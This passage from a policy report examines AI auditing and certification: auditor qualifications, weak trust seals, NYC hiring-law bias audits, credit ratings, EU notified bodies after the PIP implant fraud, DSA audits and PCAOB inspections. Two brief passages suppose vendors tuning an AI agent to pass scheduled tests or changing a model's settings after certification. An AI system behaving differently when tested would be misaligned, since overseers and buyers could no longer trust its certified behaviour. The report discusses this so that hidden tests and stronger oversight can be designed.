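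The last option was to accredit audit firms. Officials thought that assurance services varied too much for one set of requirements and that there were too few standards. They suggested that checking a firm's management system might be the most practical form of accreditation in the near term. This would have the same weakness as ISO/IEC 42001, because an accreditor could find that an audit firm had good procedures without learning whether its audits catch faults.

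The government chose to focus on people because it thought developing a profession had the most potential in the near term, although it considered a regulated body premature. In its first year, the new consortium was to draft the code of ethics and skills framework and list the information that auditors need from clients. It could then work on certification or a register, perhaps starting with auditors because auditing is relatively mature.

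The choice to qualify auditors rather than certify procedures is sensible in a market where methods change quickly, because a trained person can adapt to a new kind of model faster than a certified procedure can be revised. Research by the Alan Turing Institute for the government also found a shortage of training. Audit firms mostly teach their own staff because outside courses are expensive or impractical. But a qualification shows only what an auditor knows. It doesn't give the auditor enough time or access to do the job, or stop a client from narrowing the audit's scope.

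Accreditation has also progressed since the roadmap appeared. UKAS was then only piloting accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers, and BSI now lists UKAS among the bodies that accredit it for that standard. The roadmap scheduled certification or registration of individual auditors after the consortium's preparatory work, so this was always likely to take longer. Officials planned to open the first round of their innovation fund in spring 2026.

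### What practitioners expect from a profession

*Going pro?*, which the Ada Lovelace Institute produced with CDT in July 2025, examines what the field would need to become a profession, drawing on interviews with 15 professionals and experts in AI auditing, model evaluation, technical standards and training.

The interviewees broadly agreed that assurance should test claims about an AI system's performance and risk, and that practitioners need technical knowledge, legal knowledge and experience of risk management. They disagreed about how much of each practitioners need and how they should apply it. Auditing a bank's credit model may have little in common with auditing a social media feed.

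Some interviewees wanted consistent standards for what an audit should cover. Others said that in practice standards often limit both the audit and its results. An auditor who notices an unexpected fault may have no reason to pursue it if the standard doesn't cover it and the client has paid only for a check against the standard. Interviewees supported certifying professionals, but warned that this might not make practice consistent enough to improve its quality. They disagreed about who should issue the certificates.

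The researchers concluded that certification is no "silver bullet". They recommended modular qualifications, with separate tracks for different kinds of work, and a mix of general standards and standards for particular systems or industries. They also wanted public and private buyers to ask for assurance when purchasing AI, since governments were moving towards deregulation.

Fifteen interviews can show what kinds of disagreement exist but not how common each opinion is. Most of the interviewees also work in the field and would like it to grow, so their doubts about certification are stronger evidence than their support for it.

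*Going pro?* also defines "third party" more strictly, as an assessor who has no contract with the company being assessed. It calls paid outside auditors "second party". By that definition, most commercial AI auditors are not third parties, whatever their qualifications.

### When a seal attracts the wrong companies

A weak certificate can be worse than uninformative. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (2011), the economist Benjamin Edelman showed this for the privacy seals that websites displayed in the 2000s. The best-known issuer, TRUSTe, charged websites to display its seal and relied heavily on what they said about their own practices.

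Edelman checked which of roughly half a million of the most popular websites had TRUSTe's seal. To identify untrustworthy sites, he used data on their behaviour rather than their privacy policies. The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites, downloaded their programs and gave each site a unique email address. SiteAdvisor could then see which sites distributed spyware or other unwanted software and which addresses received spam.

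In SiteAdvisor's data, 5.4% of the sites with a TRUSTe seal were marked as untrustworthy, more than twice the 2.5% rate among the others. The difference remained when Edelman looked only at complex commercial sites, which might have had more reason both to buy a seal and to collect email addresses.

Economists call this adverse selection. A famous shop gained little from the seal because visitors already trusted it. An unknown site that planned to sell its visitors' addresses gained much more, and TRUSTe's checks did little to keep it out. Edelman's percentages imply that an untrustworthy site was about 2.2 times as likely to have a seal as a trustworthy one. TRUSTe would have had to reject about 55% of the untrustworthy sites it certified just to bring their share down to 2.5%, and even then visitors would have learned nothing from the seal about whether to trust a site.

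The study has limits. Almost 95% of the sites with seals passed SiteAdvisor's tests, so a seal did not prove bad conduct. TRUSTe certified privacy practices rather than the absence of spyware, and Edelman was an adviser to SiteAdvisor. He also found that sites with a seal from the Better Business Bureau, which had stricter entry requirements, were slightly more trustworthy than average. Adverse selection is therefore a risk of lax seals rather than of seals in general.

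TRUSTe's later history supports Edelman's account of lax checks. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of its promised yearly reviews of certified sites between 2006 and January 2013. The FTC also alleged that TRUSTe, which had changed from a non-profit to a for-profit company in 2008, had let clients go on describing it as a non-profit. TRUSTe settled for $200,000, or less than $200 per missed review. In 2017 it paid New York State $100,000 over inadequate checks for tracking software on children's websites. It changed its name to TrustArc the same year.

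Early buyers of a demanding AI certificate may be developers who are unusually careful and want to show it. A developer with a poor reputation has more to gain from a certificate that is easy to get. If large customers start to insist on a certificate, nearly every vendor will get one, and it will no longer separate good vendors from bad. Researchers could repeat Edelman's study by running the same hidden tests on certified and uncertified agents that do similar work.

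### The case for a minimum standard

Supporters of standards can reply that a certificate can be useful if it excludes the worst companies, even if it doesn't identify the best. The Ada Lovelace Institute points to the long use of assurance in aviation and pharmaceuticals. Assurance in those industries is not closely comparable to a voluntary AI certificate, since a regulator can ground an aircraft or refuse to approve a drug.

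ISO 14001, an environmental standard, is a better comparison because, like ISO/IEC 42001, it requires a management system but sets no limit on the harm. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied more than 3,000 American facilities and found that those with ISO 14001 certificates reduced their pollution more than those without. Better management apparently helped, although companies that sought certificates may have differed from the others in ways the study couldn't fully account for.

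Responsible Care, a voluntary code of conduct for American chemical companies, did worse than ISO 14001. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that its members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. The programme at that time had no outside audits and no real penalty for ignoring the code, whereas a facility needs an outside audit to get an ISO 14001 certificate.

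ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an outside audit, so its certificates may well lead companies to manage AI better. But American factories had to report their toxic emissions publicly with or without a certificate, so neighbours could see whether a factory's new management system was working. AI developers publish no comparable yearly count of the harm their systems do. Until they do, a buyer can reasonably use ISO/IEC 42001 to exclude a vendor that can't say who is responsible for its AI, but shouldn't use it to choose the safer of two products.

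### What a rigorous scheme would include

A certifier should run the system as well as read about it, and should state what result would count as a failure. The hiring software, for example, could fail if its impact ratio fell below 0.8 for any job, or if the gap between equally qualified men and women exceeded a set maximum. AIUC-1 includes technical tests, but *What is AIUC-1*, by the consultancy CompliancePoint, reports that companies can meet some controls by either implementing a safeguard or documenting one. A buyer should ask which the vendor did. Documents are still the right evidence for some questions, such as who can switch an agent off.

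If a vendor knows when the next quarterly test is due, it can tighten the agent's settings for that week. The certifier could instead open an account as an ordinary customer and run a few hidden tests at random times. Tests of this kind let SiteAdvisor find untrustworthy sites that TRUSTe had certified, and the Gujarat reform included unannounced repeat measurements. The contract would need to permit hidden tests, and the certifier would have to avoid real harm, for example by using invented customers when it tries to trick an agent into issuing refunds.

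A certificate should name the versions of the model and the software around it. After each update, the certifier could rerun a fixed set of hidden tests and require a new audit if the results changed by more than an agreed amount. Withdrawing the certificate after every change would be impractical for a vendor that updates its product daily. A switch to a new underlying model should always require a new audit. Many vendors build their agents on another company's model, so they would need notice from that company before it changed the model.

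**A published failure rate**

Suppose 100 vendors each submit one system for certification, and 20 of the systems have a serious defect. If the certifier passes them all, 20% of certified systems are defective, the same share as among applicants. If it fails 16 of the 20 defective systems and wrongly fails four of the other 80, it certifies 80 systems, of which four, or 5%, are defective.

Suppose 20 of 100 systems submitted for certification are defective. A certifier that failed 20 at random would publish the same failure rate as one that failed exactly the defective ones, but about 16 of its 80 certified systems would be defective. Certifiers should therefore also publish their reasons for failing systems and the number of certified systems that later caused serious incidents. They should base the failure rate on first attempts, because a scheme that helps clients fix faults before the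 final audit may legitimately pass nearly everyone. A certifier that was the only one to publish these figures might lose clients to one that passes everybody, so accreditation bodies would have to require them from all certifiers.

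## What happened where regulators relied on private assessors

Most of today's AI certificates are voluntary for developers. When governments require outside checks by law, they often leave the checking to private firms. According to *Mind the Gap*, a Stanford paper on AI assurance, governments already rely on such checks to some extent.

Delegation has practical advantages, since few public agencies employ people who can test hiring software, breast implants and mortgage bonds. Private firms can recruit specialists faster and serve companies in many countries, and the companies they assess pay the bill. Faveri and Auld (2023), in *Informing Possible Futures for the use of Third-Party Audits in AI Regulations*, add that a choice of auditors gives businesses flexibility. They also warn that competition between auditors can lead to a race to the bottom, and that the fixed cost of an audit burdens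 small firms most.

A legal requirement also means that the client is mainly buying permission to sell. Suppose a developer will earn £100,000 from a product, but only if it gets a certificate. A careful auditor charges £40,000 and passes 60% of such products, while a careless one charges £5,000 and passes them all. The developer can expect to make £20,000 with the careful auditor and £95,000 with the careless one. If customers could choose freely, some might refuse a product that only the careless auditor had approved, but when the law treats both certificates as equal, the developer can sell with the cheaper one.

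### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions have needed an independent audit of each tool every year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

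New York City's Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking it, although federal discrimination law still applies. Legislators hoped that publicity would push employers towards fairer tools. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability. The duties fall on employers, but most lease their tools from vendors, who hold much of the data and are often outside the city's jurisdiction.

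The law covers a tool that replaces human judgement or "substantially" assists it. The city's rules define this as relying on the tool's score alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore buy the same software and have different legal duties because one says that its recruiters give more weight to interviews. For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 practitioners and experts and read the public comments on the draft rules. They found that vendors had lobbied for narrower definitions, while campaigners had warned that employers would use the "substantially assist" test to exempt themselves.

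*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined whether job seekers could find employers' audit reports and notices to applicants. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers checked the results and emailed the employers to ask about anything they had missed. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit.

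These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool was exempt, or might have put the audit where the students didn't look. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", where an outsider can't tell whether a company broke the law or isn't covered by it. The sample was mostly employers that recruit Cornell University graduates, so it is weaker evidence about shops or warehouses.

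Employers also had a reason to keep a bad result private. A published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant or a federal regulator bring a discrimination case. The maximum fine for a single continuing violation of Local Law 144 is $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost much more. Several auditors told the researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. At least one employer published a report with ratios below 0.8 and later took it down, though the employer may simply have stopped using the tool in New York.

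### What the published audits left out

More audits were available by November 2024. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 44 reports covering 116 audits, which took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central register. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit report.

Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 impact ratios, or 2.3%, were below 0.8, the level that indicates a possible problem. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. These findings are compatible because each audit contains many ratios. The 13 different reports in Wright and colleagues' earlier study averaged about 30 ratios each. If each ratio had an independent 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, about half of such reports would contain at least one ratio below that level.

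In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the sex or race of some applicants, which makes the reported impact ratios less certain. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.8, and another 100 applicants haven't stated their sex. If all of them were women, the true selection rate for women could be anywhere from 20% to 70%, depending on how many of the 100 were selected. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for each group in turn and found that 70% of the reported ratios could be below 0.8. They accept that the applicants with missing data probably don't all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants resembled the others in sex and race, the share fell to 28%.

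The rules let auditors use invented test data when an employer has too few real records, and 16% of the reports included such data. In one case the auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Those scores have nothing to do with the tool, so a test like this will tend to find equal treatment whatever the tool does. The rules also let auditors pool records from several employers that use the same product. An employer can therefore publish an audit that contains little or none of its own data, and readers usually can't tell how much it contributed. Some employers' reports had identical results for the same vendor's tools. Pooling may be the reason, but the reports didn't make that clear.

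Auditors applied the impact ratio formula inconsistently even though the regulator had specified it in advance, as many reformers want regulators to do. The law compares each group's selection rate with that of the most-selected group, so the ratio can't exceed 1. But 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

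*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules left auditors to decide more basic questions, including how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Another described a client that had no data on applicants' sex and assumed an even split because the American population is about half female. Some employers had their own staff do the audit, reasoning that another department counted as independent.

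The law had some benefits. Auditors said it had persuaded clients to document their AI systems and discuss the risks with staff, and that some bought broader advice on using AI responsibly. It also encouraged vendors to automate the work. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe a compliance tool from their company, Eticas, and list data reliability among the problems they met while building it. Even software that applies a formula consistently can't recover records the employer never collected.

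### How the city enforced the law

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), a city agency better known for licensing businesses and handling consumer complaints, had to enforce the law. In June 2025 its commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the city council that the agency was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). It had received no new resources for the job. DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received few.

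A state comptroller's review published in December 2025 called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective" in its first two years, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026) reports that two complaints were received during the period.

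Applicants who never get an interview are poorly placed to complain, because they don't know how the software scored other people or whether the employer gave the score enough weight for the law to cover the tool.

DCWP had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and, without needing to inspect any software, found at least 17 potential violations involving audit quality, auditors' independence, data, methods and publication. DLA Piper reports that DCWP hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

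Accounts differ on whether DCWP could look for violations without waiting for a complaint. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave it no power to do so. The comptroller concluded that it could but rarely did, according to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm, DCI Consulting Group, sells audits under the law. DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its resources were limited. It fully accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, including better reviews of audits and more use of technical experts. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations other than through complaints, to study why complaints were so rare, or to investigate all the potential violations the comptroller had found.

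DCWP has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that DCWP also has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decision-making is among its priorities. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the agency contacts them. In May 2026 a council member proposed an office within DCWP to handle complaints about AI. These changes address the lack of capacity, but they don't set a pass mark for the audits or extend the law to more tools.

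### Credit ratings with legal force

American regulators gave credit ratings legal force decades before they supervised the agencies that issued them. In 1936 the federal banking regulator barred banks from buying bonds classed as speculative by recognised rating manuals. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began using the ratings of "nationally recognized" agencies in its capital rules for stockbrokers, and other regulators followed. By the early 2000s a bank needed at least $4 of its own capital for every $100 of ordinary home loans, but only $1.60 for every $100 of top-rated securities backed by such loans.

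The legal scholar Frank Partnoy called ratings of this kind "regulatory licences", because a company could be paying for legal permission as well as an opinion. David Kisgen and Philip Strahan tested the idea in *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?* (2010). In 2003 the SEC recognised a fourth agency, DBRS, which was already rating companies. Investors could read DBRS's opinions both before and after recognition, so the change was mainly in their legal effect. Companies' borrowing costs then moved in the direction implied by their DBRS ratings. A DBRS rating one step better than the other agencies' ratings was associated with borrowing costs about 0.39 percentage points lower, and the effect was larger near the cutoff used in many investment rules.

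Giving ratings legal force can also make investors less interested in their accuracy. Suppose two securities have the top rating, but one pays 5% a year and the other pays 5.5% because traders suspect it is riskier. A bank must hold the same capital against both, so it may prefer the second. The bank then has a reason not to object to the generous rating that the issuer already wants.

Before 2008, banks turned huge numbers of risky American home loans into top-rated securities. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official American inquiry, 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its highest rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The commission called the credit rating agencies "key enablers of the financial meltdown". Their models underestimated how far house prices could fall across the whole country at once, and issuers paid for the ratings, so the ratings'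 legal force was only one of several causes. But because capital rules relied on ratings, a single mistake by a few private firms affected how much capital many institutions had to hold. The SEC gained formal powers over the agencies in 2006, but Congress barred it from regulating the substance of their ratings or methods.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal agencies to replace references to credit ratings in their rules with other measures of creditworthiness. Banks now have to judge for themselves whether a borrower can meet its commitments. They may still consult ratings but can't rely on a rating alone. For many securities built from loans, banks calculate the capital they must hold with a formula that uses features of the loans and of the security. Private contracts and investment mandates still often refer to ratings, so the large rating agencies kept much of their influence.

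Replacing the ratings didn't automatically make regulation stricter. State insurance regulators, whom the Dodd-Frank Act didn't cover, had stopped using ratings to set capital for home-loan securities in 2009 and hired PIMCO, an asset manager, to estimate the losses. This removed a conflict of interest, because the issuer no longer chose or paid the assessor, but the new rules required almost no capital for losses worse than expected. Bo Becker, Marcus Opp and Farzad Saidi found in *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry* (2022) that insurers then became much more likely to keep downgraded mortgage securities than other downgraded investments, and bought more of the risky new mortgage securities.

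The Dodd-Frank Act also exposed rating agencies to greater legal penalties. Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang reported in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (2015) that agencies then rated corporate bonds lower and issued more false warnings, and that their downgrades gave investors less information. This looks more like self-protection than better analysis. Neither study isolates the effect of taking ratings out of federal rules, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong with a replacement than of whether removing the ratings was a mistake.

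### Breast implants and the EU's notified bodies

Before a company can sell certain risky products in the EU, it needs a certificate from a notified body. A notified body is an organisation, usually private, that a member state has designated to check such products. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body.

The German certifier TÜV Rheinland assessed the quality system and implant design documents of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. PIP's files described an approved medical gel, but for years the company filled most of its implants with cheaper industrial silicone. Between 1998 and 2008 TÜV visited eight times and announced every visit, which gave staff time to hide the evidence. In that period it never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested. The purchase records could have exposed the fraud, because PIP was buying too little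 approved gel for the number of implants it sold.

Surgeons noticed that an unusual number of implants were rupturing. In March 2010 inspectors from the French medical regulator went to the factory, found the unapproved silicone and stopped sales. By then hundreds of thousands of women around the world had PIP implants. A British review later found that the implants were about twice as likely to rupture as other brands. A French court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison for fraud.

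PIP had gone bankrupt, so many women sued TÜV, which argued that PIP had deceived it too. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court left liability to national law, and Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim. In France, a court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, an appeal court overturned the decision in 2015, and the Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent in 2021. A patient's chance of compensation therefore depended on where she sued and how much the court expected an auditor to check besides the paperwork.

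The EU changed the checks before the litigation ended. In 2013 the European Commission recommended unannounced visits and arranged for experts from other countries to join the assessment of notified bodies. The Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires yearly surveillance and at least one unannounced audit every five years, and provides for tests on samples. A lead auditor generally can't audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row.

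Under the stricter system, every notified body needed a new designation, and too few had one when manufacturers needed certificates. In 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for many existing devices to 2027 or 2028, partly to avoid shortages in hospitals. A government that makes audits compulsory before there are enough competent auditors may have to choose between delaying the rule and accepting weaker checks.

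### Which AI systems need an outside check in the EU

The EU's AI Act also uses notified bodies, but only for some high-risk systems. Under the Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or serves a sensitive purpose, such as recruitment, credit scoring, education or policing. The developer of a high-risk system must manage risks, control data quality, keep records and arrange human oversight. For most of the sensitive purposes, the developer checks its own compliance with these requirements.

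| Type of system | Who checks it before sale | Date for high-risk duties |
|---|---|---|
| Software for hiring, credit scoring or marking exams | The developer | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The developer, if it fully applies standards the EU has recognised; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in a product that already needs an outside check, such as many medical devices | The notified body for that product | 2 August 2028 |

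The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them in July 2026. The European Commission had proposed a delay because the technical standards that developers were supposed to follow weren't ready.

The hiring software in the earlier examples could therefore go on sale across the EU without an outside audit, but an employer using it in New York would need one every year. The EU rules are still tougher in several ways. They place the main duties on the developer, which has the model and the data, and require it to look for and reduce bias rather than only publish ratios. They are also harder to avoid. A developer can argue that its system isn't high-risk because it does only a narrow preparatory task, but not if the system profiles people, as software that ranks CVs normally does. National authorities can demand a developer's documents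 and data and, under stricter conditions, its source code.

Self-assessment avoids paying an outsider for a certificate of doubtful value, but it leaves the authority as the only independent check. If the authority never opens the files, nobody outside the company verifies the developer's declaration of compliance. Separate rules require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The Commission's AI Office can test these models itself or appoint experts to do so, but no notified body has to approve them before release.

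### Yearly audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company meets its duties, which include handling reports of illegal content, keeping a public archive of adverts and reducing risks to society. The audit firm must not have sold the company other services related to the matters it audits in the previous year, and its fee must not depend on the result. The company must publish the report and explain how it will respond to any recommendations.

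The first reports appeared in late 2024. EY audited Google and Meta, KPMG audited TikTok, and FTI Consulting audited X. Their findings can't show whether the firms would agree about the same platform, because each platform normally has a single auditor. If KPMG approved TikTok's advert archive and FTI Consulting criticised X's, the reason might be a difference between the archives, between the auditors, or both.

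The duties are often vague enough that auditors can interpret them differently. Platforms must, for instance, deal with reports of illegal content in a "timely" and "diligent" manner. If one auditor accepts an average response time of 24 hours and another accepts a week, platforms that perform very differently could both pass. Under the detailed rules on DSA audits, each platform supplies the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. The auditor can find them inadequate, but audits of different platforms still start from different benchmarks. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) remarks that American and European law in general often leaves the meaning of an AI audit vague.

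The overall verdicts are even harder to compare. For each duty, the auditor's conclusion is positive, positive with comments, or negative, and one negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. A platform with 50 duties and an independent 97% chance of satisfying the auditor on each would have only a 22% chance of avoiding a negative overall opinion. A platform with one minor failure gets the same verdict as a platform with 20 serious ones, so a reader has to compare the reports duty by duty.

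Blind repeat audits, in which two firms check the same duty on the same platform, would show whether auditors agree. They could start with the advert archive, because both firms could run the same searches and count the missing adverts. The firms would probably agree less about whether a platform had done enough to reduce risks to elections. If the Commission paid for a few of these repeat audits each year, it would learn which duties need clearer criteria.

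The Commission can find violations without relying on the audits. In December 2025, after its own investigation of about two years, it fined X €120 million over misleading verification badges, the design of its advert archive and barriers to researchers' access to data.

### What a regulator must be able to do itself

Checking the assessor's paperwork would not have been enough in most of these cases, because the worst problems lay outside the assessor's task. TÜV assessed PIP's quality system while PIP changed the gel. New York's auditors could follow the rules and still rely on records from other employers. In an example from Faveri and Auld, an auditor had inspected a factory in Rana Plaza, a building in Bangladesh that collapsed in 2013 and killed 1,134 people, but the code of conduct used for the audit didn't cover the building's structure. A regulator therefore needs enough expertise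 to decide what an audit must examine and to notice when it no longer covers the important risk.

An AI regulator also needs its own sources of information. Surgeons could see ruptured implants and investors eventually saw mortgage bonds default, but a rejected job applicant usually sees no evidence that a hiring tool was faulty. AI regulators therefore can't rely on complaints as much as medical regulators can, and need powers to look for harm directly, for example by obtaining a tool's decisions or sending it test applications. These powers must cover vendors as well as employers.

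Rerunning an audit on a preserved copy of a model is cheaper than cutting open implants, and a regulator can recheck a sample, as the engineers did in Gujarat. If 20 of 200 published audits had serious flaws and the regulator thoroughly rechecked 20 at random, it would have almost a 90% chance of finding at least one flawed audit. But a fraud like PIP's would be easier with AI because a developer can change a model's settings without buying any materials, so regulators need hidden tests as much as certifiers do.

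The regulator first has to know whom the law covers. New York could have required every large employer to declare which hiring tools it uses and why it thinks any of them are exempt. A false declaration would be a violation that DCWP could prove, whereas a missing audit does not by itself show that the employer broke the law. A central register would also have shown which audits had disappeared or never been renewed.

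Finally, the regulator must decide what happens after a bad result. An automatic ban below a fixed score would give clients a strong reason to find a lenient auditor, just as capital rules based on credit ratings gave issuers a strong reason to find a lenient rating agency. New York attached no consequence to a bad ratio, so employers had nothing to gain from publishing one. As a middle course, a ratio below 0.8 could trigger an investigation in which the employer has to explain the gap and show whether a fairer tool would work as well. The auditor would supply the evidence, but an official would decide whether the employer could keep using the tool, and would need to understand the evidence well enough to disagree with the auditor.

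## Who should oversee the auditors

A regulator with a small staff can't recheck every audit it relies on, but it can decide who may be an auditor, inspect a sample of their work and stop bad auditors from continuing. The PCAOB has done all three for the auditors of American listed companies since Congress created it in 2002. California and Illinois passed laws on AI auditing in 2026, but neither state provided for routine inspections of the auditors.

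### An "auditor of auditors"

Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit to oversee the auditors of advanced AI. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need final approval from the government. It should also be able to change its methods as fast as private companies do, which is a reason not to make it an ordinary government agency.

Policymakers would have to create this body. In the meantime, Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for independent research on the number and quality of audits, and to make the results public. Their proposed accreditation programme would have several tiers and separate endorsements for specialities, so a firm that tests cybersecurity well would not automatically qualify to judge whether a chatbot encourages self-harm. Firms could fill gaps in their expertise by subcontracting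 or forming a consortium.

One set of proposals for rigorous audits would give an inspector something to check. Auditors would follow a standard process but choose their own tests and measures, and could widen the scope when they found a problem. Where possible, they would automate their procedures so that someone else could repeat them. The developer could correct factual errors in the report but not influence its conclusions. An inspector could therefore rerun the tests, compare drafts with the final report, and ask why an auditor didn't follow up a warning sign.

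The inspector could use the four assurance levels to judge how much work to expect from an auditor. Suppose a developer claims that only 20 employees can copy its most advanced model. At level 1, an auditor might accept the developer's list of names. Level 2 requires more access to private information and less reliance on the company's word, so the auditor might check the access logs and interview staff. If an auditor sold a level 2 audit but looked only at the list, the overseer could punish a clear breach instead of arguing about whether the audit was "thorough".

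An overseer would also have to keep up with ongoing audits. Brundage and colleagues want periodic reviews of a company's management, extra reviews after a major release or serious incident, and automated monitoring of anything that changes quickly. An overseer who looked only at an auditor's report from last year could miss that the auditor had ignored the monitoring since then.

Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and AIUC. These organisations could gain work if audits became compulsory, although the overseer would inspect them too.

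### The PCAOB's record

Every year the PCAOB inspects firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, and it inspects smaller firms at least once every three years. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, read the working papers for the riskiest parts and question the staff who did the work. They record a serious deficiency when the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it, even if the company's accounts were correct.

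The PCAOB publishes a report on each firm but doesn't name the clients. It keeps its criticisms of a firm's internal quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within a year. For serious violations, it can fine firms, ban individuals and revoke a firm's registration.

According to PCAOB staff, 34% of the audits they inspected in 2021 had at least one serious deficiency. The figure rose to 40% in 2022 and 46% in 2023, then fell to 39% in 2024. At the four largest firms it fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024.

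These rates are worrying after two decades of inspections, but they don't represent all audits, because inspectors deliberately pick many risky ones. If 100 of 1,000 audits are risky, and half of those are deficient along with 10% of the other 900, the overall rate is 14%. An inspector who looks at 80 risky audits and 20 ordinary ones would typically find a rate of 42%. Changes over time are also hard to interpret, since a rise could mean worse audits, stricter inspectors or a riskier selection.

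Better evidence comes from comparing auditors who face inspection with auditors who don't. Some foreign governments barred PCAOB inspectors, although auditors in those countries had clients listed in the United States. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux found that auditors the PCAOB could inspect gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits.

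In *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020), Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett compared companies whose auditors became subject to inspection at different times. They found that investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings news once oversight had begun, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. Neither study directly counts correct audits, but together they are fairly good evidence that the prospect of inspection makes auditors more careful.

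Inspections can also fail if a firm learns in advance which audits will be examined, or if nobody acts quickly on what the inspectors find. KPMG hired people from the PCAOB, and some of them obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. KPMG staff then improved the paperwork for those audits before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 the firm paid the SEC, the American securities regulator, $50 million over this and over staff cheating on training exams. In 2024 the SEC shut down the audit firm BF Borgers, which it accused of a fraud affecting more than 1,500 company filings. PCAOB inspectors had already criticised the firm's audits, but it had kept working for its clients.

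The PCAOB's political position has weakened. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished it and given its duties to the SEC. The provision failed only because the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that it didn't belong in that kind of bill. The SEC's chairman then asked the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, to resign, and she left in July. The SEC has since appointed new leaders for the PCAOB and approved a smaller budget for 2026. Earlier in 2025 the PCAOB had withdrawn a rule that would have made audit firms publish figures such as staff turnover and partners' workloads. An AI overseer built on the same model would probably face similar pressure, and much sooner if developers disliked its first decisions.

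### California: a register and a designation

California's register of AI auditors is due by 1 January 2029. Under the law, as published in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" audit from that date without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. An audit is covered if it examines controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law. Voluntary audits that developers buy to impress customers usually won't be covered.

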